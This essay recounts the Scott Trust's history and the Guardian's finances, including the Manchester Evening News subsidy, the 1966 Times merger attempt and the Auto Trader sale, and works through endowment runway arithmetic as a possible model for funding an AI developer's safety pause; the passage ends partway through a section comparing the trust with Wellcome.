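# The Scott Trust, the Guardian's losses and the idea of an endowment for an AI pause

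## What the Scott Trust is and how an endowment absorbs losses

The Guardian is a British news organisation that began in 1821 as a Manchester newspaper and now has readers in more than 180 countries. Ponsford (2026), in *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*, reported revenue of £282m for the year to March 2026 and an editorial staff of 865. In most recent years the Guardian has spent more than it earned, and its owner, the Scott Trust, has covered the difference.

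John Russell Scott, whose family owned the Guardian, set up the Trust in 1936. Since 2008 it has been a limited company that may not pay dividends. Its main purpose under its governance framework is to keep the Guardian financially secure and editorially independent for ever (Scott Trust, 2025). A second purpose, promoting press freedom and liberal journalism, applies only as far as it is consistent with the first. The link between money and editorial freedom goes back to John's father, C. P. Scott, who edited the paper for 57 years. In an essay for its centenary in 1921, he wrote that a newspaper "has to pay in the material sense in order to live". He also thought a newspaper was much more than a business, and wanted the editor to walk "just an inch or two in advance" of the business manager.

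The arrangement is relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI developer might promise to pause, meaning it would stop training or releasing more capable models for a while for safety reasons. Such a promise is worth little if the company could not survive the loss of income. One possible way to replace that income is an endowment, a pool of investments kept to support a purpose over the long term. The Guardian has had one since 2008.

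The Scott Trust owns two main companies. Guardian Media Group (GMG) publishes the Guardian, and The Scott Trust Endowment Limited holds the investments, worth £1.35bn in March 2026. The Trust created the second company after a governance review in 2021, to manage the investments separately from GMG. The Scott Trust Endowment (2024) reported that the transfer of assets was complete by March 2024. Each year the chief executive and the editor-in-chief draw up a budget. The GMG board approves it, and the Trust has the final say and decides how much money GMG gets from the endowment. The endowment's board advises on how that sum will affect the fund in the long run. The people who spend the money therefore do not control the fund, although the editor-in-chief sits on the Trust's board.

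### Channels of commercial pressure

The Guardian's *Annual report 2024/25* (2025) goes too far in claiming that the paper's ownership leaves it "entirely free from political and commercial influence". Commercial pressure, meaning influence on decisions through money, can come from a proprietor, shareholders, lenders, advertisers, funders or competitors, and ownership by a trust deals with only some of these. More generally, the Reuters Institute's *Is There a Better Structure for News Providers?* warned that people often recommend trust and charitable ownership of news on little evidence about how well it works.

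Katharine Viner, the Guardian's editor-in-chief, used the annual report to criticise the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times for pulling planned endorsements of Kamala Harris in 2024. She blamed billionaire owners who worried more about their other business interests than about their titles' independence. Viner is not a neutral witness, and an owner's motives are hard to prove, but someone who owns a newspaper alongside companies that a government can hurt has a reason to keep the newspaper quiet. The Scott Trust has no such proprietor behind it. It keeps an owner's powers, since it appoints and can dismiss the editor and approves the budget, but nobody on its board stands to collect a dividend from how they use those powers.

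The Scott Trust is the only shareholder in Guardian Media Group (GMG), so GMG has no share price to defend and no outside investors who could sell the paper to a bidder against the Trust's wishes.

Lenders are absent too, but here I would credit the money more than the legal form.

The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to March 2025 reported that the group had "no debt or serviceable equity". The governance framework allows the GMG board to approve borrowing, but GMG has little need to borrow while its owner has investments to sell. A trust with the same rules and an empty fund would soon have to seek bank loans.

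Advertisers can still take their business elsewhere, regardless of who owns the Guardian. They paid £63.7m in 2024/25, or 23% of revenue.

The Guardian also still depends on several kinds of funder. Readers provided £175.7m that year through subscriptions, contributions and newsstand sales, nearly two-thirds of revenue. None of the 1.3 million recurring digital supporters can threaten the paper alone, though a large number could hurt it by leaving together over a shared grievance. Philanthropy provides much less, as part of a £36.5m remainder that also includes content licensing, job listings and events. But that money comes from fewer donors, and a donor who pays for a particular project has an obvious reason to care how it turns out. Some support comes through theguardian.org, a US nonprofit with its own board, to which the Scott Trust appoints one director.

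Trust ownership does least to protect the Guardian from competition. Rival publishers compete for the same reporters and readers whoever owns the paper, and staff cost the group £186.5m in 2024/25, more than half of its operating costs. The Trust's directors also list falling search traffic and the unknown effect of AI among the pressures forcing the paper to adapt. It has to adapt even with an endowment to pay for the changes.

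### Accounting loss and cash outflow

An accounting loss is the amount by which a year's costs exceed its income, regardless of when the cash moves. It includes wear on equipment, unpaid bills and changes in the value of unsold investments. Cash outflow is the cash that the operating business spends in a year beyond what it takes in. Ponsford points out that when the Guardian talks about its losses, it means cash outflow.

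The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in the Scott Trust accounts for 2023/24 and 2024/25:

| £m | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Group operating loss | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| Gains, mostly on investments | 70.3 | 21.6 |
| Group result after tax | 25.1 profit | 12.9 loss |
| GMG cash outflow | 36.5 | 24.3 |

Investment gains explain why the group made a profit in the year its publisher used more cash and a loss in the year the publisher used less. The group's overall result therefore moved in the opposite direction from the newspaper's own finances.

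Cash outflow can mislead as well. It fell by a third between the two years, while GMG's adjusted operating loss, which excludes depreciation of equipment and software, barely moved, from £33.9m to £32.7m. Much of the difference is due to timing. In 2024/25 the group booked £10.5m of redundancy costs and added £8.7m to its provisions for items such as severance and legal claims. Those costs were already in the accounting loss, but the group had not yet paid them. But the outflow also includes some spending that GMG could presumably cut in an emergency, because it aims to break even in cash before what it calls strategic investments, such as a new recipe app.

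The draw, the money taken from the endowment in a year, can also differ from the outflow. In 2024/25 the investment side of the group produced £45.4m in cash. GMG used £24.3m of it, and the Trust itself used £4.8m, partly for a restorative justice programme addressing the paper's historic links to slavery. Nearly all the rest went into the group's cash balance.

### Cross-subsidy and endowment

A cross-subsidy covers one business's losses with the profits of another under the same owner. The Scott Trust supported the Guardian this way for decades. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review, written from inside the paper, described a loss-making Guardian whose owner had "a number of highly profitable businesses" to support it. The Trust later sold most of them. As a result, Alan Rusbridger, the editor from 1995 to 2015, wrote for the American Press Institute, the paper could now rely on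 an endowment of more than $1bn. He added that even this sum could not fully protect a newspaper while the economics of news were changing so much, and that the Guardian still had to control its costs tightly.

A sale of this kind changes the owner's risks more than its expected income, because the price of a business roughly reflects the profits that buyers expect from it. A sister company can fail, and one that depends on advertising may well fail in the same years as the newspaper. A fund can spread its money across many industries and countries, and its owner can sell part of it within weeks or months. But being able to sell so easily also makes it easier to overspend. Under a cross-subsidy, the sister company's profit roughly limits the losses the owner can cover without borrowing or selling something. The owner of an endowment can spend more than the yearly return and use up capital,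 and only the board's discipline can prevent this.

### How long a fund lasts

Let E be the value of the fund and r its real return, the return after inflation. A fund that earns 5% while prices rise by 2% has a real return of a little under 3%. Let D be the draw, the amount withdrawn at the end of each year, which rises with inflation so that it always buys the same amount.

After one year the fund holds E(1 + r) − D. It keeps its value if the draw equals the return, so the sustainable draw is

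D = rE

With a larger draw the fund shrinks, a smaller fund earns less, and the decline speeds up. After n years it holds

E(1 + r)ⁿ − D[(1 + r)ⁿ − 1]/r

Setting this to zero and solving for n gives the runway, the number of years until the money is gone:

n = −ln(1 − rE/D) / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a fund of 100 and a real return of 3%. A draw of 3 lasts for ever: the fund grows to 103, pays out 3 and is back at 100. With a draw of 8 the fund falls to 95 after one year, 89.9 after two and 84.5 after three. Here rE/D is 3/8, and the formula gives 15.9 years. Cash under a mattress would have lasted 12.5 years, so the investment returns buy a little over three more.

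The runway in years, for a fund of 100, depends on the return and the draw like this:

| Yearly draw | r = 1% | r = 3% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | for ever | for ever |
| 4 | 29 | 47 | for ever |
| 5 | 22 | 31 | for ever |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

When the draw is small, how long the endowment lasts depends mostly on the return. At a draw of 4, it lasts 47 years with a 3% return and indefinitely with a 5% return. At a draw of 50, good investing adds only a few weeks, so the endowment is effectively cash.

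A fund that has to last only for a fixed time can be much smaller than a permanent one. The same equation, solved for E, gives the sum needed to pay D for n years:

E = D[1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]/r

A fund that earns 3% a year must start at about 37 to pay out 8 a year for five years, and at about 267 to pay out 8 a year forever. A newspaper that intends to publish indefinitely needs the larger fund, while a company that intends to stop work for a few years could manage with the smaller one, provided it can cover its costs from revenue again afterwards.

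The formula also gives a rough idea of how long a fund can replace advertising income. If every advertiser had left the Guardian in 2024/25 and no costs had fallen as a result, the yearly outflow would have risen from £24.3m to £88m, about 7% of the endowment at the time. At a real return of 3%, the fund could have covered that for almost 19 years. This estimate is crude, since GMG would no longer need its advertising staff and would surely cut other costs long before year 19. But it does suggest that one angry advertiser has little hold over the paper, largely because the fund is so big relative to advertising income.

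This assumes a steady return, which no real fund gets, and the order of good and bad years matters. If the fund of 100 loses 20% in its first year, it holds 77 after the draw of 3 that was meant to be permanent, and the sustainable draw falls to 2.3. If the owner keeps taking 3 and the fund earns 3% a year from then on, the money runs out in about 50 years. The Trust's directors count a severe market downturn among the group's principal risks, and their safeguards include rules on how the fund spreads its investments and how much it keeps in assets it can sell quickly.

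## 1936–2002: The family gives up its shares and an evening paper pays the losses

For most of the twentieth century the Guardian had no endowment, but its owners took no dividends and, from 1924, its sister paper, the Manchester Evening News, made a good profit. C. P. Scott and other members of his family had bought the Manchester Guardian, as it was then called, in 1907. When he retired as editor in 1929 he kept most of the shares, and Time quoted him, at 82, as saying of the staff, "I could still sack the lot if I were not satisfied." His son Edward took over as editor, and another son, John Russell Scott, already ran the business side.

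### Two deaths and the 1936 deed

C. P. Scott died on 1 January 1932, and Edward and John inherited the company. The brothers began drafting an agreement on what should happen to the shares if one of them died. John wrote to Edward about it that April, but Edward drowned on 22 April without having read the letter. He had been sailing on Windermere with his son Richard, who swam ashore. The letter survives, and Rylands Collections' *The Sons of C.P. Scott, and The Scott Trust* (2017) reproduces the envelope, on which someone wrote "recovered unopened". John bought his brother's shares, as the draft agreement had proposed, and became the only ordinary shareholder.

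The two deaths showed how exposed the papers were to death duties, a tax on what a person owned when they died. The tax depended on what the shares would sell for, and someone like Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the Daily Express, would have paid a great deal for them, not least because of the Evening News. But the Scotts did not pay themselves dividends, so an heir would have had little cash to pay a large bill. At an illustrative rate of 40%, the tax on shares worth £1m would have been £400,000, or 200 years of John's £2,000 salary, and his heirs would probably have had to sell.

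Edward had worried about this before he died, according to Victor Keegan, a Guardian journalist and trustee who told the Trust's history in the Reuters Institute collection. The paper asked the Inland Revenue, the tax authority, to treat it differently because it never intended to pay a dividend. The Revenue refused. David Ayerst, the Guardian's historian, wrote that the Revenue saw the policy as "a whim" rather than an obligation. That view was reasonable, since the next Scott could have changed the policy.

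John's solution, on 10 June 1936, was to transfer all the ordinary shares, worth over £1m, to seven trustees. He could have left them to his sons and nephews, or sold them and been rich. The deed required the trustees to see that the papers were "carried on, as nearly as may be, upon the same principles as heretofore". The word "heretofore" echoed the will of John Edward Taylor, the founder's son and the paper's owner before the Scotts, who had wanted future editors to run it in the same spirit. The duty was loose, because trustees could reasonably disagree about whether a change of city, price or readership broke with those principles, and the deed's phrase gave them no guidance on how much money they might lose in upholding them.

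Gavin Simonds, John's legal adviser and a future Lord Chancellor, warned him that trying to rid himself of a property right was "very repugnant to the law of England". But John kept the power to appoint and dismiss trustees, and he chaired the Trust himself. According to Rylands Collections, the seven original trustees included his son Laurence, his nephew Evelyn Montague, and the editors of the two papers, W. P. Crozier and William Haley. The 1936 deed was meant to protect the Guardian from a forced sale after John's death, but during his life the paper depended on him about as much as before. If he had turned against an editor, he could have replaced the trustees with others who would dismiss that editor.

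### Remaking the Trust in 1948

Twelve years later, lawyers advised that the shares would be taxable if John died while the deed was still in force. This was urgent because he was 69. The risk arose because the deed allowed the Trust to accumulate income, which means keeping it and adding it to the capital. This probably mattered because English law let a private trust accumulate income only for limited periods, one of which was the lifetime of the person who created it. If John's death ended the accumulation, a new right to the income would begin that day, and the tax applied to property that passed from one person to another at a death.

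The remedy was to dissolve the Trust and start again. In November 1948 the trustees chose five beneficiaries, four of them grandsons of C. P. Scott. A solicitor told the five men that they now owned all the shares in the company outright and could do what they liked with them. If the company was still worth £1m and they held it equally, each man's shares were worth £200,000. The five then settled the shares on a new Scott Trust and, with three others, became its trustees.

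For that short interval, the Guardian's future depended on whether five people would give away their shares as everyone expected. Presumably no contract could have bound them to do so, because the new trust would be separate from the old one only if the shares were truly theirs to give. It helped that the trustees had picked men who had grown up with the paper, several of whom had careers in it. The plan relied on a loyalty that tax law could not create, and a different family might have kept the money.

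John also gave up his exclusive right to choose trustees, and from then on the trustees filled vacancies themselves. Brown (1995), in *Talk of the Trade*, wrote that the right was to end at his death, but the two versions differ by only five months, because John died on 5 April 1949. The Revenue still claimed death duty, then dropped the claim after three years of legal argument. If John had died the previous autumn, under the old deed, the trustees would have had a much weaker case and might have had to sell the Evening News to pay.

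After that the company had no proprietor. Brown was right to call the trustees "a self-perpetuating elite". Nobody could buy a seat among them or inherit a majority, but no outsider could remove them if they neglected the job. For the next eighteen years they mostly left the job to the managers.

### Why the Trust could not last for ever

Remaking the deed did not remove a more basic legal limit. In English law a trust splits ownership between trustees, who hold and manage the property, and beneficiaries, who are entitled to benefit from it. Someone must have the right to take the trustees to court if they misbehave, so a private trust must usually have people or companies as its beneficiaries, and a liberal newspaper tradition does not qualify. Charities are exempt because the state can go to court on the public's behalf, but the Scott Trust was not a charity, and the law does not accept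 political purposes as charitable.

A private trust is also subject to the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long people can control property after their death. The traditional limit was the lifetime of someone already living, plus 21 years. Lawyers who wanted a trust to last as long as possible would name a group of children and count from the death of the last survivor. The Scott Trust's lawyers used C. P. Scott's great-grandsons. According to Keegan, the trust was to end twenty years after the last of a number of them died, and no later than 2030. The trustees would then have had to hand the assets over to someone.

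Until then it was a discretionary trust: the trustees could choose which of the eligible people, if any, received something, and nobody had a fixed share. In practice nobody received anything. Keegan calls the original beneficiaries "theoretical", which is accurate except for the few days in 1948 when five of them owned the company.

The Observer, then under separate ownership, also had a trust. In 1952 it brought a friendly court action to find out whether the trust was valid while its main founder was still alive. The Spectator (1952) reported that the court upheld the trustees' powers and the continuity of the trust but struck out a provision giving the profits to various charitable undertakings because it was too uncertain. The magazine listed the Manchester Guardian among the papers with comparable safeguards.

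Tax was a more persistent threat. In 1975 a Labour government proposed a capital transfer tax that included periodic levies on trusts that did not distribute their income. The Scott Trust never distributed its income, and almost all its wealth was in newspaper shares, so it would have had to find cash or sell part of the business to pay each levy. The Guardian, whose editorials had supported a fairer distribution of wealth, asked for an exemption, and the Revenue refused. The threat ended only after the editor, Alastair Hetherington, and others lobbied Harold Wilson, the Prime Minister, and Denis Healey, the Chancellor, in person.

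This episode is awkward for a paper that values its independence. The ownership structure was meant to keep owners' money problems away from the editor, yet the editor had gone to ask the government for a favour that an owner with an ordinary tax bill would not have needed. Hetherington already knew Wilson well. Ian Aitken, a Guardian political writer, noted in the London Review of Books' *Changing Faces* that the two men met 106 times in all, and that many colleagues thought the closeness unhealthy. There is no sign that Hetherington softened the paper's coverage in return for tax relief, and Wilson may simply have liked the Guardian.

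Parliament later created a special tax rule for newspaper trusts. Section 87 of the *Capital Transfer Tax Act 1984* applies to trusts whose main property is shares in a newspaper company, and allows newspaper publishing companies to count among the permitted beneficiaries, as if they were employees. HMRC's *IHTM42990*, guidance for tax staff, says to treat these trusts exactly like employee benefit trusts, which generally escape the periodic charge. The rule suits a trust like the Guardian's because the newspaper itself can be the beneficiary. It is uncertain whether Hetherington's lobbying influenced the rule. The rule did not remove the Trust's end date, and in 2008 the trustees replaced the Trust with a company instead of waiting for 2030.

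### The Manchester Evening News pays

The Guardian needed money as well as legal protection, and for decades most of the money came from the Manchester Evening News, which John Scott had bought in 1924. It was a popular local paper, and by the 1960s it had no competing evening paper in Manchester. The Guardian relied on this subsidy most after it moved to London. It dropped "Manchester" from its title in 1959, began printing in London in 1961 and moved its editorial offices there in 1964, according to Archives Hub's *Papers of Alastair Hetherington*.

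Laurence Scott, John's elder son, planned the move. He had been a trustee from the start, and became managing director in 1947 and chairman in 1949. His reasoning, which Aitken takes from Geoffrey Taylor's history of the paper, was about advertising. The Guardian was already gaining readers in the south, but trains had to carry their copies from Manchester, and a Manchester shop had no reason to pay more to advertise to people in Surrey. Each new southern reader therefore lost the paper money until national advertisers came in at national rates. Printing in London was meant to win those advertisers.

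The idea was sensible, but Scott's forecast was far too hopeful. London added to the losses instead of producing a profit, and the Evening News had to cover them. Scott made things worse with unsuccessful property speculation and a risky printing venture.

The Spectator's *The Battle for 'The Times'* (1966) reported that the Guardian was losing £500,000 a year that November, while the Evening News was earning "well over £1 million". The column openly sided with the Guardian's rival Lord Thomson, and the numbers are round, so they are best treated as approximate. On these figures, the subsidy worked, since the evening paper earned at least twice what the morning paper lost. By the formula for a sustainable draw, a fund earning 3% after inflation would have needed nearly £17m to cover the Guardian's losses.

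The margin was thinner than it looks, though. Thomson owned 20% of the Evening News. If that entitled him to a fifth of the profit, the Guardian's side kept about £800,000 of every £1m, and covering the Guardian's £500,000 losses would have left about £300,000 for tax, new presses and Laurence Scott's other ventures. The subsidy also depended on one newspaper in one city.

The arrangement also caused resentment at the Evening News. Its journalists suspected, with some reason, that they were paid less so that the company could keep a paper whose staff looked down on them. Brian Redhead, their editor, called the Guardian his "kept woman". Yet the trustees regarded the two papers as close to equals for many years, and the first trustees had included the editor of the Evening News. An investment fund has no staff to resent where its returns go, which may be one of the less noticed advantages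 of an endowment.

The losses also led to pressure on the editor. Laurence Scott persistently tried to persuade Hetherington to take the Guardian down-market, hoping for a circulation that would justify the move to London. His persistence suggests that Hetherington kept refusing. So the commercial pressure that the Trust was supposed to keep out came from one of its own trustees, a member of the founding family. Although the Trust had removed an owner's profit motive, a manager with large losses to explain can push in much the same direction.

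### The proposal to merge with The Times

By the mid-1960s Laurence Scott had mostly stopped believing that the Guardian could survive alone. He tried to merge it with The Times, which was also losing money (about £300,000 a year, according to the Spectator).

The best-known attempt came in the autumn of 1966. Gavin Astor, whose family owned The Times, had signed a contract to sell it to Roy Thomson, the Canadian proprietor of the Sunday Times. The sale had to wait while the Monopolies Commission judged whether it was in the public interest. Meanwhile, two newspapermen, Claude Morris and Anthony Berry, were assembling a rival consortium. On 20 November, according to *‘Times’ Move* (1966) in New Zealand's The Press, several Sunday papers reported that this consortium would merge The Times with the Guardian.

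A writer for The Spectator had telephoned Laurence Scott the day before. Scott would not say whether he was involved. The writer suggested that the Commission would surely dislike a deal that closed a national newspaper even more than it disliked Thomson's, and Scott called this "a very reasonable point of view". The directors met on the Tuesday. A spokesman then announced that the company had considered making its own offer or joining the consortium, and had decided that neither was "in the interests of the public" (The Press, *‘The Times’ Sale*, 1966).

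Hetherington led the opposition inside the paper. He had the most obvious personal reason to object, because a merger would have cost him his job. He did not become a trustee until 1970, so he had no vote on what the owner did. In an account published by Fleet Street Heritage, a retired member of the Guardian's staff says that managers had pursued the scheme "behind the editor's back".

Hetherington's ally was Richard Scott, who had swum ashore as a boy in 1932. Richard was now the Guardian's Washington correspondent and had chaired the Scott Trust since 1956. He had taken the chairmanship lightly, reportedly going ten years without attending a trustees' meeting. He flew to London and backed Hetherington against his own cousin. Leapman (2011) wrote in *Richard Scott* that this stand earned him a reputation as the paper's saviour.

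The trustees held the ordinary shares, so they could replace the directors and block any merger of the company. These powers were of little use to most of them because they had not been told what was happening. Keegan describes the Trust of those years as passive, and Laurence as a "dominant trustee" who took the first steps towards a merger without informing most of the others. Francis Boyd, the political correspondent who sat on the Trust, was so discreet that his colleagues tried to guess the state of the company from his face.

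Accounts differ on what stopped the plan. The Spectator's writer had gathered that Laurence's fellow directors overruled him, which would make it a decision by the company's board. Keegan credits the intervention of Hetherington and Richard Scott. Leapman says Laurence abandoned the idea under pressure. These accounts may all describe the same few days, since the directors would have had good reason to vote against a deal if they knew that the chairman of the trust, the company's only ordinary shareholder, opposed it. None of the accounts describes a formal vote by the trustees.

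Leapman doubts that the merger would have happened even if Laurence had pressed on, because The Times had strong reservations. Astor had a binding contract with Thomson, and nobody could make him sell to someone else. William Haley, one of the Guardian's seven original trustees, was by then at The Times and stood by the sale to Thomson. The Guardian also had a fifteen-year agreement for the Sunday Times to print it, and breaking it would have meant paying Thomson substantial compensation. Thomson was the Guardian's printer and part-owner of its most profitable paper, and he was about to become its strongest competitor.

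Leapman says that Laurence wanted the merger partly to keep The Times out of Thomson's hands. That cannot have been his only reason, because Aitken says he also explored a merger with The Times after Thomson had bought it. He seems mainly to have wanted a way out of the losses. He could have argued that he was being faithful to the deed. If the Guardian was going to close, a merged paper with some of its staff and opinions might have been the nearest thing to "heretofore" still possible. The wording of the trustees' duty did not rule out such a merger, and people who believed in the duty equally strongly took opposite sides.

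In 1966 the Trust probably mattered mainly because its 1936 deed had taken the shares out of family ownership. If John Scott had left his shares in the usual way, Laurence, his elder son and the head of the company, would very likely have controlled a large block of them, perhaps a majority with his brother and sisters. Richard, a foreign correspondent with a low opinion of his cousin's plan, would have had none, because John had bought out Edward's side of the family in 1932. Under the deed, the cousins were only two of several trustees, so Laurence needed more agreement than he could get. The deed did not, however, make the trustees watchful.

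The Evening News mattered at least as much. The Guardian was losing money in 1966, but the company as a whole was not, so no bank or bidder could force the trustees into a deal. The history of Reuters, the news agency, suggests what can happen when money runs short. From 1984 its trustees could stop any one investor from holding more than 15% of the votes, and they used that power to fight off bids for two decades. But when the agency came under severe financial pressure, they agreed to a merger that left the Thomson family's holding company with 53%. Leonard Berkowitz, in the same Reuters Institute collection, says that the structure sheltered Reuters but could not spare it from having to respond to that pressure. The trustees had good arguments for the deal and obtained promises about independence in return, but they waived the 15% limit for the one buyer with enough money to make that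 worthwhile.

After refusing the merger, the Guardian had to live with its losses. "The Guardian may die, but it will not be immediately merged", the Spectator's writer concluded. In December the MP David Winnick cited the paper in the Commons as an example of the newspaper industry's financial crisis (Hansard, 1966). On 21 December the government approved Thomson's purchase (Hansard, 1966). The Monopolies Commission had accepted that The Times and the Sunday Times together would be "formidable competition" for the other quality papers but did not think this a reason to block the sale, according to a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. The Guardian had to make hard spending cuts. Laurence Scott gave up the post of managing director in October 1967 but remained chairman until 1973.

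A few months after the crisis, Richard Scott said that the company was "not an ordinary commercial firm" and had to be viable only so that it could go on publishing the Guardian. On this view, the profits of the Evening News were there to be spent, and losses at the Guardian were acceptable as long as something else could cover them.

### What "profit-seeking" meant

The trustees paid only slightly more attention after 1966. When Richard Scott invited Keegan to join them in 1982, he warned that Keegan might not find it very exciting. The managers still gave the trustees very little information before meetings.

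The Guardian's finances improved in the meantime for reasons that had little to do with the Trust. Peter Preston, editor from 1975, raised the circulation past the half-million that Laurence Scott had hoped for. Aitken reads Taylor's history as more or less crediting the paper's survival to Rupert Murdoch, the owner of rival papers, whose defeat of the print unions cut costs across the industry. Selling shares in Reuters, the news agency that British newspapers owned jointly, also helped. Few had thought of the shares as an investment, but the papers could sell them when Reuters floated on the stock market in 1984. Then a boom in job advertisements brought the Guardian itself into profit for a time.

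Against this background, Hugo Young, a Guardian columnist and the Trust's chairman, led a review of the Trust in 1991 and 1992. One group held, as most of the early Scotts had, that the paper would never make money and that the Trust should run it as a public service. The managers thought this would encourage indiscipline. Young settled the dispute by including the word "profit-seeking" in the resulting statement of purpose. As Keegan quotes it, the statement commits the Trust to securing the Guardian's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity, as a quality national newspaper without party affiliation and "as a profit-seeking enterprise managed in an efficient and cost effective manner".

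The managers of a "profit-seeking" paper must try to make a profit, and they cannot use the excuse that the Guardian is too worthy to be businesslike, but the paper can still lose money. The statement does not limit yearly losses or say how many bad years the Trust should accept before it changes the editor, the managers or the paper. I would not quite call this an oversight, because a fixed limit might have forced the trustees to damage the paper in a recession that it could have survived. But without a limit, the trustees had to judge how large a loss to accept, and their judgement would be only as good as their information.

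The review gave trustees more figures and a larger part in long-term strategy. It also kept executives to less than a third of the membership, so that they would not be judging their own work. The Trust defined itself as a court of appeal for disputes between the editorial and managerial sides, roughly the role Richard Scott had improvised in 1966. It still drew heavily on insiders. When the trustees met in January 1995 to choose Preston's successor, five of the ten came from the Guardian or the Evening News, according to Brown's list.

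The Trust promised independence "in perpetuity", although by law the Trust itself had to end by 2030. Its call for profit also soon became harder to meet. In 1993 the company bought the Observer, a struggling Sunday paper, so the Evening News and the group's newer businesses, including a stake in the car-advertising magazine Auto Trader, had two national newspapers to support.

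## 2003–2014: Auto Trader is sold and the money invested

In the 2000s Auto Trader took over from the Manchester Evening News as the business that paid for the Guardian. John Madejski had set it up in 1976 as a magazine of cars for sale. GMG already owned 48% of its publisher, Trader Media Group, and in 2003 bought the rest from the company's managers and BC Partners, a private equity firm. Such firms buy companies with investors' money and a lot of borrowing, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. The Media Leader's *GMG Buys Up AutoTrader Publisher* reported that GMG would pay almost £600m for the other 52%, which valued the company at £1.14bn. GMG probably borrowed most of the price, since it had debts of £462m the following spring.

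Car dealers pay Auto Trader to list their cars. Buyers look where they expect to find the most cars, and dealers advertise where they expect to find the most buyers, so the biggest listings service tends to stay the biggest. Local newspapers once had the same advantage in their towns but lost it when classified advertising moved to the web. Auto Trader kept its advantage because it built a leading website while the magazine was still selling 340,000 copies a week. By 2008, according to Guardian Media Group's *Annual Report 2008* (2008), more than 90% of British car retailers did business with Trader Media, and digital had earned more profit than print for the second year running. The magazine closed in 2013.

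The British magazine Prospect put Trader Media's cash operating profits in 2010 at about £120m a year. The Guardian and the Observer had used an average of £38m a year over the previous six years, including spending on equipment and other investment. Before interest and tax, the car-listings business therefore earned about three times what the newspapers needed. In 2006 it also made up nearly all of GMG's value, which Prospect estimated at £1bn, and GMG's directors decided that this was too much to have in one company.

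### The 2007 deal

In May 2006 Paul Myners, GMG's chairman, announced that the company would sell a minority stake in Trader Media on the stock market. A flotation was still the "preferred option" the following February, according to Press Gazette's *GMG considers private equity bid for Auto Trader* (2007), but three private equity firms had approached GMG and it had asked for their proposals. A month later GMG agreed to sell 49.9% to one of them, Apax Partners. Carolyn McCall, GMG's chief executive, later told Prospect that the company's advisers thought a flotation was uncertain and expected a private equity buyer to pay more.

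Different reports give different figures for the sale: that Apax paid £284m, that it paid £675m, and that GMG received £700m. The figures differ because of Trader Media's debt. Apax Partners (2007) announced that the deal valued Trader Media at £1.35bn, but that was before subtracting the roughly £350m the company already owed, so GMG's shares were worth about £1bn. Trader Media then borrowed more, and the cash went to GMG. The new debt reduced the value of the shares to about £570m, and Apax paid £284m for just under half of them.

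| GMG's position | £m |
|---|---|
| Value of the business | 1,350 |
| Debt before the deal | −350 |
| **GMG's shares before the deal** | **1,000** |
| Cash from new borrowing | 429 |
| Cash from Apax | 284 |
| Value of the 50.1% GMG kept | 285 |
| **Total after the deal** | **998** |

Guardian Media Group reported receiving £713.3m from the sale. Subtracting Apax's £284m leaves £429m from the borrowing, slightly more than Prospect's round figure of £400m. The two totals in the table nearly match, which suggests the figures are right.

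The Independent's *Loss-making Guardian papers helped by Auto Trader sale* gave the price of Apax's stake as £675m, which is half of the £1.35bn valuation. That would be right only if the company had no debt. The figure is close to the amount GMG received, but mostly by coincidence, because GMG would have received a different sum at the same valuation if the amount of new borrowing had been different.

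GMG had turned more than two-thirds of its holding into cash and still owned just over half the company, but its remaining stake was much riskier. If the business lost 10% of its value, or £135m, its debt would stay the same and the shares would lose 24%. The loans' "covenant-lite" terms reduced the danger, because the lenders had given up most of the regular financial tests that would have let them step in when profits fell. Apax described the loan package as the first of its kind in Europe to raise new money. Lenders would not have agreed to it two years later. By then, some were so short of cash that Trader Media bought back part of its debt at about half price, for a gain of £28.6m.

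### Emap, radio, property and a first fund

GMG put the largest part of the money into another purchase with Apax. In March 2008 they bought Emap, which published trade magazines such as Nursing Times and Retail Week and ran trade events. GMG paid £307.9m for a 29.54% stake. In that year's annual report, McCall called Emap and Trader Media "safe-haven" assets, with low volatility and strong cash generation.

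This may have been a fair description of the businesses, but not of GMG's shares in them. Prospect estimated that each company had about £700m of debt, and trade magazines and car dealers both do badly in a recession. Because GMG shared control of both companies with Apax, accounting rules treated them as joint ventures, and their debt did not appear on GMG's own balance sheet.

The recession arrived within months. Apax cut the value of its own Emap investment from £300m to zero in 2009, according to a Daily Telegraph report that Prospect cites. GMG waited until its 2009/10 accounts to write Emap down by £96.5m and its radio stations by £63.9m, as The Media Leader's *GMG posts £171 million pre-tax loss* reported. A write-down lowers the recorded value of an asset, which adds to the accounting loss but not to the cash outflow. Apax's valuation turned out to be too low. Emap, renamed Top Right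 Group, contributed £35m to GMG's results in 2012/13, according to City A.M.'s *Guardian losses narrow to £30m*.

The radio and property ventures did worse. Prospect estimated that GMG spent £170m on them. GMG had bought most of the new radio stations before it received Apax's money, partly with a bank loan that it repaid the day the Trader Media sale completed. The stations depended on advertising, and in 2007/08 they made an operating profit of only £0.1m before write-downs. The property business sold software to estate agents and ran a house-hunting website. GMG formed it in June 2007, just before the housing market fell, partly from bits of Trader Media that Apax did not want. The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2014* (2014) lists £61.7m from selling subsidiaries in the year GMG sold the radio stations and £16.7m in the year it sold the property business, together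 less than half of what Prospect estimated GMG had spent on them.

The other large investment was £200m in a fund that outside managers spread across many countries and kinds of asset. This was the start of today's endowment, but at first it was a minor part of the plan. In 2007, Press Gazette's *Guardian £14m loss no profit for two years* reported that GMG had set up a £100m fund for investments outside the media, and that McCall expected to sell the rest of Auto Trader eventually to pay for more acquisitions. GMG still meant then to support the Guardian mainly by owning other media companies.

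The fund's managers began investing in mid-2008 and lost 9.3% by the end of the year, according to a later Scott Trust report on its performance. Their benchmark, a mix of assets chosen for comparison, lost 12.1%. GMG also had to take out "meaningful amounts of capital" in those early years to keep its businesses going. It was a bad time to sell investments, but GMG could turn the fund into cash, whereas it could not have sold part of Emap to pay the Guardian's wages in 2009.

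### The Wellcome comparison

In 2010 Prospect argued that GMG should have sold all of Trader Media in 2007 and put the £1bn into an ordinary endowment. The article's writer had just published a critical study of private equity, so was hardly neutral, but the argument rests on figures anyone can check.

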